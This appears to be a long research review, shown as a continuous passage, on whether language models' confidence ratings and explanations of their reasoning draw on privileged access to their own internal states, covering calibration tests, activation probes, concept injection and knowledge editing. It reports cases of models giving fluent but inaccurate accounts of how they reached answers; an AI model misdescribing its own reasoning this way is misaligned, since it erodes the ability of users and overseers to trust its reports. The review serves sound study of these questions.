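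These correlations describe the models as a group. To test whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model, the researchers used pairwise calibration. Suppose model A reports that it can answer the hare question and model B reports that it can't. This counts as a success if A gets the question right and B gets it wrong, and as a failure if the reverse happens. Kendall's tau summarises these comparisons over all questions. It is 1 if differences in confidence agree perfectly with differences in performance, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

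Covariance shows what this measures. With $C$ for a model's yes or no and $Y$ for whether it is right,

$$\text{Cov}(C_A - C_B,\; Y_A - Y_B) = \text{Cov}(C_A,Y_A) + \text{Cov}(C_B,Y_B) - \text{Cov}(C_A,Y_B) - \text{Cov}(C_B,Y_A).$$

The first two terms measure how well each model predicts its own success, and the last two how well each predicts the other's. If each model's replies fit the other's results as well as they fit its own, the terms cancel.

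The average tau was close to zero, at 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the harder mathematics set and 0.072 on the easier one. The researchers also shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping its replies and results together. This removes the last two terms of the equation and leaves only each model's success at predicting itself. Except on the easier mathematics set, the shuffled data gave much higher values than the real data, so the low real values don't simply mean that the models were bad at predicting success; what they could predict about themselves also applied to other models.

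The small values that remained were statistically significant, but they could come from differences in overall accuracy. If a weak model always answered "no" and a strong one always answered "yes", their answers would match their relative accuracy even though neither had assessed any particular question. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every set except the easier mathematics problems.

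### Solving the problem when asked about confidence

On those problems, tau stayed at about the same level even for models of similar accuracy. The researchers then divided the models into those trained to reason at length and those that were not. Pairs with one model of each kind had a median tau of 0.129, while pairs of the same kind showed no significant effect.

A possible reason, based on the explanations that accompanied the replies, is that the reasoning models often solved a problem when asked only whether they could, then reported how the attempt had gone. The researchers counted a response as an attempt if it had at least three of five signs, such as the word "therefore", numbered steps or a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test this rule against, so they checked a sample by eye.

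Moran and Whiting exclude these cases because they want to measure what a model knows about its abilities without using them. A model that solves the problem first can base its confidence on its attempt, which an observer who sees only the question doesn't have. These cases are therefore a good example of confidence computed for a particular answer rather than of self-knowledge the model had in advance.

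The researchers regard the lack of an effect between two reasoning models as expected because both models are calculating, but this isn't obvious. If both attempt each problem, and one reaches a solution where the other gets stuck, the first should be more confident and more often right. Perhaps two strong models seldom differ on these problems, or perhaps a model often gives high confidence to its own failed attempts.

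### A model's judgement against the average of all models

In a further test, the researchers chose representative models and asked each the same yes-or-no question 20 times, with random sampling. They used the share of "yes" replies as the model's confidence and compared it with the average of all the models' single replies. They also trained a simple classifier on surface features of the question and the model's written explanation, such as length and the number of hedges. The table gives the AUROC of each of the three methods for predicting whether the representative model would be right.

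| Questions | Model | Its own judgement | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General facts (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Exam subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Contracts | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
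| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average predicted a model's success better than the model did in six of the seven cases, and the two were nearly equal in the other. This counts against relying on a single model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement contains no private information. Averaging cancels random errors, so the average could be more accurate even if each model's judgement contained a little information about itself that the others lacked. A better test would be whether adding a model's own judgement improves a prediction that already uses the average.

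The classifier's results suggest that models don't use all the information in what they write when they judge their own accuracy. On contracts, Gemini Flash's own judgement was slightly worse than guessing, but the classifier predicted its success well from the questions and the model's explanations. When a version of the classifier also read the model's attempted answer, a long explanation was the strongest sign of failure. Unlike the model, the classifier had been trained on a record of which answers the model got right and wrong.

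### Reading activations where models disagree

A model's statements may leave out information that its activations contain. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for model-specific information in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had answered. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, one probe used Llama's activations and another used Gemma's for the same question.

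On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own activations had no reliable advantage over other models' activations in predicting their accuracy. Gemma's activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' accuracy, so they may represent questions better in general. These results agree with what Xiao and colleagues found when they trained models to predict each other's success.

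The researchers suspected that agreement between models was obscuring a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detected only whether Gemma would succeed could also predict Llama's results quite well.

To solve this, they tested the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other wrong. They still trained each probe on all kinds of questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict Gemma's success from Gemma's activations and then reverse that prediction. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with the best of the other models' activations, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen 3 32B, a larger model that the researchers added as a check.

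| Model whose success the probe predicts | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA (facts), disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

On disagreements about facts, a model's own activations were consistently more informative than another model's, but on mathematics they were not. Including Qwen 3 32B weakened the results on Mintaka, the third factual set.

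Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own activations close:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance, so the distance was about 0.50. The outside probe therefore scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for the other models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA gives scores of roughly 0.49 to 0.57 for their own probes. At the best layer, rather than on average, those scores are about 0.53 to 0.61. So even a model's own activations, read this way, barely predict which of two disagreeing models is right.

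The disagreement subset also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Gemma's activations learns to treat signs that Gemma will succeed as signs that Llama will too. On this subset, Llama is right only when Gemma is wrong, so those signs now indicate that Llama is wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors caused by this reversal, rather than from information in Llama's activations.

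This doesn't undermine the basic finding, because Gemma's activations could mislead the probe in this way only if they held information specific to Gemma. But the gap overstates what a model's own activations would add in ordinary use, which was close to nothing on the full sets. The researchers also argue that if disagreements were merely harder questions, both kinds of probe should get worse by similar amounts, whereas the outside probes got much worse. The reversal would produce that pattern too, which weakens their argument.

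### Facts and mathematics

The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects memory retrieval, which differs between models because they have learned different facts.

The model-specific part of the signal may instead reflect recognition of names. The researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from each question and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. A model trained on a lot of text about a painter may have distinctive activations for the painter's name. The model would compute this signal afresh each time the name appeared, but the signal would reflect only familiarity with the name, which is called cue familiarity. The researchers didn't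 run this test on the disagreement subset, so how much of the model-specific part comes from names is unclear.

For mathematics, they conclude that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure and can be detected by any model. Another possible explanation is timing. The models wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, and a solution may go wrong because of a slip halfway through. Activations at the end of the question can't contain information about that slip because it hasn't happened yet. This would also fit the behaviour of reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's experiment, where the attempt supplied information that a judgement made in advance lacked.

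The evidence on mathematics is also uneven, because the MATH set had more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of the main models, while the other set, GSM1K, had only 142 to 216.

### Acting on confidence in the Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman's Delegate Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, uses neither probes nor confidence ratings. The model first sees 50 questions with its own earlier answers, and is told which questions a teammate got right but not which it got right itself. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should delegate those.

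Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He measured the correlation between their decisions and whether they had answered correctly in an earlier test, controlling for surface signs of difficulty. These included the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation was often significant but never above 0.3. When he used uncertainty between the answer options instead of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

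Surface features were often at least as influential, and models sometimes used them badly. Several models delegated factual questions more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. These models seem to rely on a generalization about which questions are hard that is wrong for them.

Ackerman acknowledges another explanation for the positive results. Developers may have trained some models to predict which types of question they would answer well or badly, and the models could apply that training without using any internal signal. He thinks this is unlikely to explain all the results, because models from many developers succeeded, including on obscure facts that nobody would have prepared them for. But his conference slides still list it as an explanation he couldn't fully exclude.

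His controls also don't remove what models have in common. They mostly describe the question or how hard it is for people, but a question that most graduates would fail may be easy for every large language model, and one that looks easy may be hard for all of them. A model could therefore do well in the game using only knowledge of which questions are hard for language models in general. To isolate knowledge specific to one model, the analysis would also need to control for how often other models got each question right.

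### How the results fit together

| What the researchers measured | When | What they compared it with | Model-specific information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no about ability | Mostly before answering | Other models' replies and results | Almost none, unless the model tried the problem first |
| Activations | At the end of the question | Other models' activations | A little on facts, none on mathematics |
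| A choice to answer or delegate | When the model sees the question | Surface signs and difficulty for people | Not separated from what models share |

The effects in the first two results are of similar size, although the results look opposed. When half the answers are right and half the predictions are "yes", each 0.01 of AUROC above chance corresponds to a correlation of 0.02. An AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 is then a difference in correlation of about 0.03 to 0.07, while Moran and Whiting's average tau on SQuAD was 0.037. This comparison is rough because the measures, models and questions differ. It suggests that "privileged knowledge" and "no signs" may both describe a very weak signal, though the advantage in activations held up better to the researchers' checks.

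A yes or no also can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 95% sure. When models give graded ratings, they seem to rely heavily on how well known the subject is. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.312 with the subject's fame and at 0.211 with whether the model knew the fact, while Claude's followed both about equally. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. Even that small effect could reflect knowledge that models have in common, since the paper compares each model's knowledge with fame and not with what other models knew.

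Most of these tests took place before the model answered, so they provide little evidence about the assessment that Gemma 3 27B appears to store after its answer. That assessment could draw on how the model produced the answer. But an observer can read the answer too, and Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Results are also mixed on whether models predict their own behaviour better than others can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds none.

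## Whether reports about reasoning draw on the reasoning

Suppose a user asks the model how it found the answer "form", and it replies that hares rest in shallow hollows in the grass and that it remembered the name for such a hollow. That reply may describe what happened inside the model, or it may just be the kind of reason people usually give for an answer about animals. In the second case, the model would have given the same reply however it found the word.

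A model's explanation of its reasoning is harder to get right than its confidence rating. The explanation lists steps that the model may never have taken, whereas the rating is a single number, and the model can come close by giving the number it usually gives.

### Explanations from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain their own judgements by considering what kind of cause would plausibly produce that kind of response, rather than by remembering the process. People assess this plausibility using theories they already hold, some from their culture and some from experience.

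In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have.

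People can also overlook a real cause. In another study, people chose among nylon stockings on a table, and position affected their choice. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

Nisbett and Bellows compared people who had made a judgement with outsiders who hadn't. Women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied whether the file mentioned her good looks, her excellent academic record, a cup of coffee she had spilled or a car accident she had been in, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders saw only a brief description of each factor and guessed its influence. The researchers measured each factor's real influence by comparing the average ratings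 of readers who had and hadn't encountered it.

| Quality | Correlation of readers' reports with real influence | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about their intelligence ratings, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

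The study is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, and averages can't show whether an individual reader knew what had influenced her. Critics later reanalysed the data and argued that the results do show some access. Nisbett and Wilson themselves claim only that people's access is too weak to make such reports accurate, not that people have none.

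On this theory, people draw mainly on standing knowledge to explain themselves, even if they put the explanation together on the spot. They can also use a little private information. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may be applying a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly recalling that no one she strongly dislikes was there.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

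Researchers can examine a language model's internal process as well as its explanation of that process. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, which are internal patterns that the researchers labelled. They traced which features led to a given output, then tested their conclusions by suppressing features in the original model.

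The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, which together give 95. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so the different wording hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

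They suggest that the two abilities come from different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add without a description of its method to copy. People's explanations describe how people add, so a model that imitates them will describe carrying digits regardless of how its circuits add. This closely matches Nisbett and Wilson's account, except that the model takes its explanations from training text rather than from a surrounding culture.

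Still, it is clearer in this case that the explanation was wrong than where it came from. The researchers traced the features behind "95", but not those behind the words "carried the 1". A model that tried to read its own process and failed could also give a wrong account. The account matched the textbook method, which makes recitation much more likely but doesn't prove it. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since people often use it to ask for a justification they can check.

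The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One sum in one model shows that an explanation can be fluent and wrong, but not how often this happens.

A correct explanation also wouldn't settle whether the report draws on the reasoning. When the same model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the researchers found features for Texas at an intermediate step. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model was using that step. If it then explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would be right. But anyone who knows some geography would give the same explanation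 without looking inside the model, just as the outsiders were right about the intelligence ratings.

### Inferring a setting from the text

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding standard than Nisbett and Wilson's. They count a report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The report does not have to be more accurate than an outsider's.

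Some reports describe steps the model could not have taken. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

They do accept a second case, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. If the model gives token $i$ a logit of $z_i$, software draws it with probability

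$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1 would have 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.5, and 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. Text written at a high temperature therefore tends to be more surprising and contains more mistakes.

In one example at a low temperature, the model noted that its responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. The temperature had affected the text, which had affected the report, so the report met the definition. With the same prompt at a high temperature, the model didn't give an accurate report.

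Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have learned of it the same way. They therefore require privileged access, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard but limits the outsider to no more computation than the model uses.

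They then tested four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting.

A second experiment compared three estimates of a sentence's temperature: one by the model that had just written the sentence, one by the same model in a separate prompt, and one by a different model. None was better than guessing, and the model that had just written the sentence had no advantage.

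These results count against the models' temperature reports, but they provide little evidence about introspection in general. Software applies the temperature after the model has computed its logits, so the setting doesn't affect the activations until the chosen tokens are fed back in as text. The model therefore has no information about the temperature that isn't also available to anyone reading the text. Also, when every estimate is at the level of guessing, an advantage for one of them would be hard to detect.

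Song and colleagues cite a contrary result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning, because these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Later tests of self-prediction have had mixed results. Even a clear advantage in self-prediction wouldn't show that a model can explain its reasoning, since it could predict its answer by starting to work it out. For example, Claude could predict that it will answer "95" and still describe the wrong method.

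### Reporting a planted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided the problem of outside knowledge by changing the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he sets four conditions a report must meet to demonstrate introspection. It must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature reports. The model must also register the state before describing it.

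The last condition excludes correct answers that the model gives without having recognised anything. For example, if researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the push.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. The prompt explained that the researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one, a question whose answer the injection alone should not determine. In his example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

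Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name are known to be grounded in the model's state. Other details, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented. He doesn't directly show that the fourth condition is met, but he argues that a correct "yes" must have involved some internal recognition.

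*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how the detection works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Kumaran and colleagues found stored confidence. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. When researchers inject a concept, features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of gates. The answer therefore combines a default with evidence from that run, and a confidence rating may do the same.

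The researchers also tested whether the model reports injected concepts only because they push it toward saying "yes". If detection depended on a single such direction, adding the difference between two concepts and adding the reverse of that difference could not both trigger it. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model readily detected individually, so a single push toward "yes" may contribute to detection but can't fully explain it.

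The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from training after the model has learned to continue text. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, still lacked the ability after it was trained to imitate good responses, and first showed it when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

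Gemma also doesn't normally show much of this ability. At a moderate injection strength, it detected 10.8% of concepts and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. Training one small addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. The model may therefore have learned to deny having internal states more often than its internal evidence warrants.

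These results support the general-ability account for this kind of report, because one procedure works on many concepts, including new ones. But noticing a disturbance is much simpler than describing a chain of steps. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, and an injected "bread" vector might make the model say "bread" without it inspecting its internal state. The evidence for access is therefore strongest for detecting a disturbance, which is the least informative part of the report.

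### Information that doesn't reach the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested open models with up to about 15 billion weights and found no ability to detect changes to their own computation. He altered parts of the computation while the models processed ordinary test questions, for example by scaling activations, and asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked this in sham runs, where he altered nothing. The models' answers separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

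However, the activations did contain information about the change. In the two models he studied most closely, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, a probe on the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75.0% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. He also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 400 added activation patterns to report such patterns. It made no mistakes on 100 new patterns and 100 shams. Training can therefore connect a model's reports to its activations, even for patterns the model has not seen.

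Ferrara's findings may conflict less with those of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* than they seem to. He tested smaller models, and an altered calculation may be harder for a model to detect than an added coherent concept. He also required answers in a fixed data format. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

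His overall figure also comes from only two models, Qwen and Mistral. Qwen gave the same answer on every trial he could score, so its AUROC is 0.5 even if it detected something too weak to change its answer. Most of the other models answered only a few questions from each test set.

Qwen gave the same answer each time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration than after a sham, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This could be a faint form of self-monitoring. It could also be what Ferrara calls first-order leakage, in which the disturbance spreads to the output and lowers the stated confidence directly, without the model detecting the change.

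These studies provide little evidence about the most capable models of 2026. The newest Claude model in Lindsey's experiments was Opus 4.1, from 2025, and the later studies used open models. Lindsey found the best performance in the most capable models he tested, so newer ones may do better, but he also found the trend was uneven and depended on how developers had trained each model after pretraining.

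### Ratings that follow the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a different obstacle when they asked eight open models to rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations per model. They compared these ratings with readings from probes. They built the happiness probe, for instance, from responses a model wrote when told to be happy or sad. Such a probe needn't detect anything like a feeling, but adding its pattern to the activations made responses seem happier to a judge.

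The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the response before the question. Across the four states, an increase of one standard deviation in that reading went with an average increase of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. For the reading at the start of the reply, after the question, the average increase was 0.09 to 0.33. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings fell.

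The researchers conclude that asking a model about its state changes that state by the time the reply starts. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the probe readings just as far, so the change may come more from preparing a numerical answer than from attending to feelings. The earlier activations were still available, but the ratings made little use of them along the directions the probes measured.

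This resembles computing a report on request, whereas Gemma's confidence depended on activations from before the request. The comparison is loose because Martorell and Bianchi averaged the earlier reading over the whole response, which could hide a signal that a model stores at one position.

They also found that a rating can depend on an internal state without measuring it. Steering the models along the probe for a state changed the rating of that state by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points. But the rating followed its own probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. The steering experiments on confidence may likewise show that a report depends on an internal state without showing that it measures that state.

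### Whether reasoning leaves a stored signal

One of Lindsey's experiments had a result similar to the findings on stored confidence. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply. On the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word, the model described the word as intended.

The visible text was the same both times, so the model's later account depended on activations from before the inserted word, which resembles cached retrieval. The layer where injections most affected detection of an inserted word was also earlier than the layer where they most affected detection of an injected thought, which suggests a different mechanism.

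Lindsey thinks the model checks its earlier intention to determine whether it produced the word. A simpler possibility is that the injection made the conversation seem to be about bread, so the word no longer looked out of place. In either case, the model is judging whether a word was likely to come next, which is closer to confidence than to an explanation of how it chose the word.

Models store parts of their reasoning in a form they could use when writing later text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the preceding line break. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. As with Gemma's confidence, the model stored information at a line break and used it several tokens later. A model explaining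 why its line ended in "rabbit" could attend to that position and retrieve the plan.

But stored information doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. The activations that produced 95 remained available while the model explained its addition, yet it described carrying the 1. To explain itself correctly, it would have had to recognise those activations as an approximate sum combined with a last digit, and describe that in words it had probably never seen anyone use. Giving a confidence rating requires much less, because one stored quantity can determine the rating and people's writing contains many ways to express doubt.

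The evidence is also stronger for reports of confidence than for reports about reasoning. When Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations after an answer, its reported confidence changed but the answer stayed the same. None of the experiments on reasoning shows an explanation changing when the method changes and the answer stays the same.

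## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Two of the five accounts, on-request and answer-time computation, are about when a model forms its confidence, and the other three are about what that confidence is based on. A model could fit one account from each group, so no single experiment can rank all five.

The table's two timing columns assume that the model evaluates its answer. Each of the other columns assumes that the rating comes only from the source it names.

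| Experiment | On-request computation | Answer-time computation | Standing knowledge | Default level | General ability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push activations just after the answer toward high confidence | No change | Rating rises | Either | No change | Either | Run |
| Let only the post-answer position read the answer | Rating disrupted | Rating survives | Rating survives | Rating survives | Either | Run, with mixed results |
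| Teach facts, leave ratings untrained | Rises at once on those facts | Rises at once on those facts | Lags | No change | Rises at once on those facts | Run in part |
| Tell the model, falsely, that it fails such questions | Little change | Little change | Falls | No change | Little change | Proposal |
| Rate many answers to one question | Ratings differ | Ratings differ | Ratings match | Ratings match | Ratings differ | Run in part |
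| Train ratings in one subject, test in another of equal difficulty | No prediction | No prediction | Ranking hardly improves | Only the average changes | Ranking improves | Run without matched difficulty |
| Remove one confidence direction in both subjects | No prediction | No prediction | Ranking worsens in one | Only the average changes | Ranking worsens in both | Proposal |

### Changing what a model knows

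Researchers could train a model on the answers to questions it used to get wrong, without giving it confidence ratings or feedback on its accuracy. If the model computes its confidence for each answer, its ratings should rise as soon as it has learned the facts. If it relies on a stored belief such as "I am bad at rare animal words", its ratings should lag, because the training included no information about its improved accuracy. If researchers instead removed facts the model knew, computed ratings should fall along with accuracy, while ratings based on a stored belief should stay high.

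The numbers in this example are invented. The researchers teach half of a set of animal words and remove half of a set of capital cities.

| Questions | Accuracy before → after | Rating before | Rating after, if computed | Rating after, if a stored belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal words, taught | 20% → 90% | 40% | 85% | 40% |
| Animal words, not taught | 20% → 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Capitals, removed | 95% → 25% | 90% | 45% | 90% |
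| Capitals, left alone | 95% → 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model with a default level of 80% would state 80% in every row. The useful quantity is the change on the altered questions minus the change on the others:

$$D = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{altered}} - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{unaltered}}.$$

If the model computes its rating for each answer, $D$ would be +45 points for the animal words and −45 for the capitals, whereas if the rating reflects a stored belief, $D$ would be zero for both. The subtraction is needed because training on short, definite answers could make a model sound more confident about everything.

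Park and colleagues came close to this experiment when they taught Qwen2.5 1.5B fictional facts before training its self-reports. The model learned about half of the answers, and the published figures suggest that its "yes" replies rose at once, from about 23% to roughly half. But its $d'$ went from 0.23 to 0.20, so it said "yes" nearly as often on questions it got wrong as on questions it got right.

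That looks more like familiarity than evaluation. But it is weak evidence about better models, because this model's ratings also barely distinguished the real trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't. A fair test would start with a model whose untrained ratings are already informative.

Familiarity is also the main confound when ratings do rise on the right questions. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how an intervention can change an internal state and also change the report by another route, so that the report is correct without depending on the state. Here, the other route could be the familiar wording of the training questions.

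To remove this confound, the researchers could show the model the untaught questions as often as the taught ones, but with a different answer each time. Both halves would then be equally familiar, but the model would have a settled answer only for the taught half. Because contradictory answers might train the model to report uncertainty on those particular questions, the researchers should also include another group of questions in training without any answers.

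Researchers could also do the reverse, leaving the model's knowledge unchanged but telling it that it failed nine out of ten similar questions. This should affect its reported confidence more if the report comes from a stored belief than if it comes from evaluating the answer. But models may just follow the prompt, as most did when Saxena and Upadhyay added sentences about confidence to the models' reasoning. A lower confidence rating would show that the model can use a record of past failures, but not that it normally uses one.

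### What editing does to confidence

Some researchers have changed single facts in a model and then measured its confidence. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited facts in ten open models, for example making "Syria" the answer to a prompt about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship. When they reworded the prompts, models edited with two of the three methods were mostly less confident relative to their accuracy than the originals.

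They suggest that this happens because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other answer. If an edit gives each new answer a probability of 60%, a model that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time, with an average token confidence of only 60%. A rating the model computes from its own evidence could therefore rise less than accuracy. The size of $D$ can be interpreted only by comparing it with the change in token probabilities.

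*CaseEdit* (2025) finds that a single edit leaves some probability on the old answer, and that a model becomes less certain of an edited fact as other edits accumulate.

Even facts outside the edits may not be a reliable baseline. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested Qwen2.5 7B on unedited facts, measuring how strongly it preferred one of two answers: the one it remembered or a different one from a supplied passage. After 1,000 edits with a gentle fine-tuning method, its score on MMLU exam questions was unchanged at 62.75%, but the strength of its preference was a worse predictor of whether its choice was correct. A standard measure of this, the average error as one accepts less and less confident choices, rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size.

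Anand also trained models on shuffled answers, so that each question got another question's answer. With a more aggressive fine-tuning method, 100 shuffled edits narrowed the spread of the model's preferences about as much as 100 intended ones, so the narrowing in that case came from the fine-tuning and not from the facts. A knowledge-change experiment needs the same control, as well as a check on general ability. After 1,000 edits, three of Anand's five combinations of model and editing method scored at chance on MMLU, although every edit still counted as a success.

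Confirming that a model has lost a fact is harder than confirming that it has learned one. Xie, Cao and colleagues show in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that edited models often still produce the original fact, even when they score nearly perfectly on the usual tests. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that tests can greatly overestimate removal if they leave out related facts that the model holds with low confidence. If the model can still retrieve a supposedly removed fact, a high confidence rating may be accurate rather than out of date. *RESTOR* (2024) provides a useful check by comparing the probabilities of the correct answer, a planted false one and random ones at each stage.

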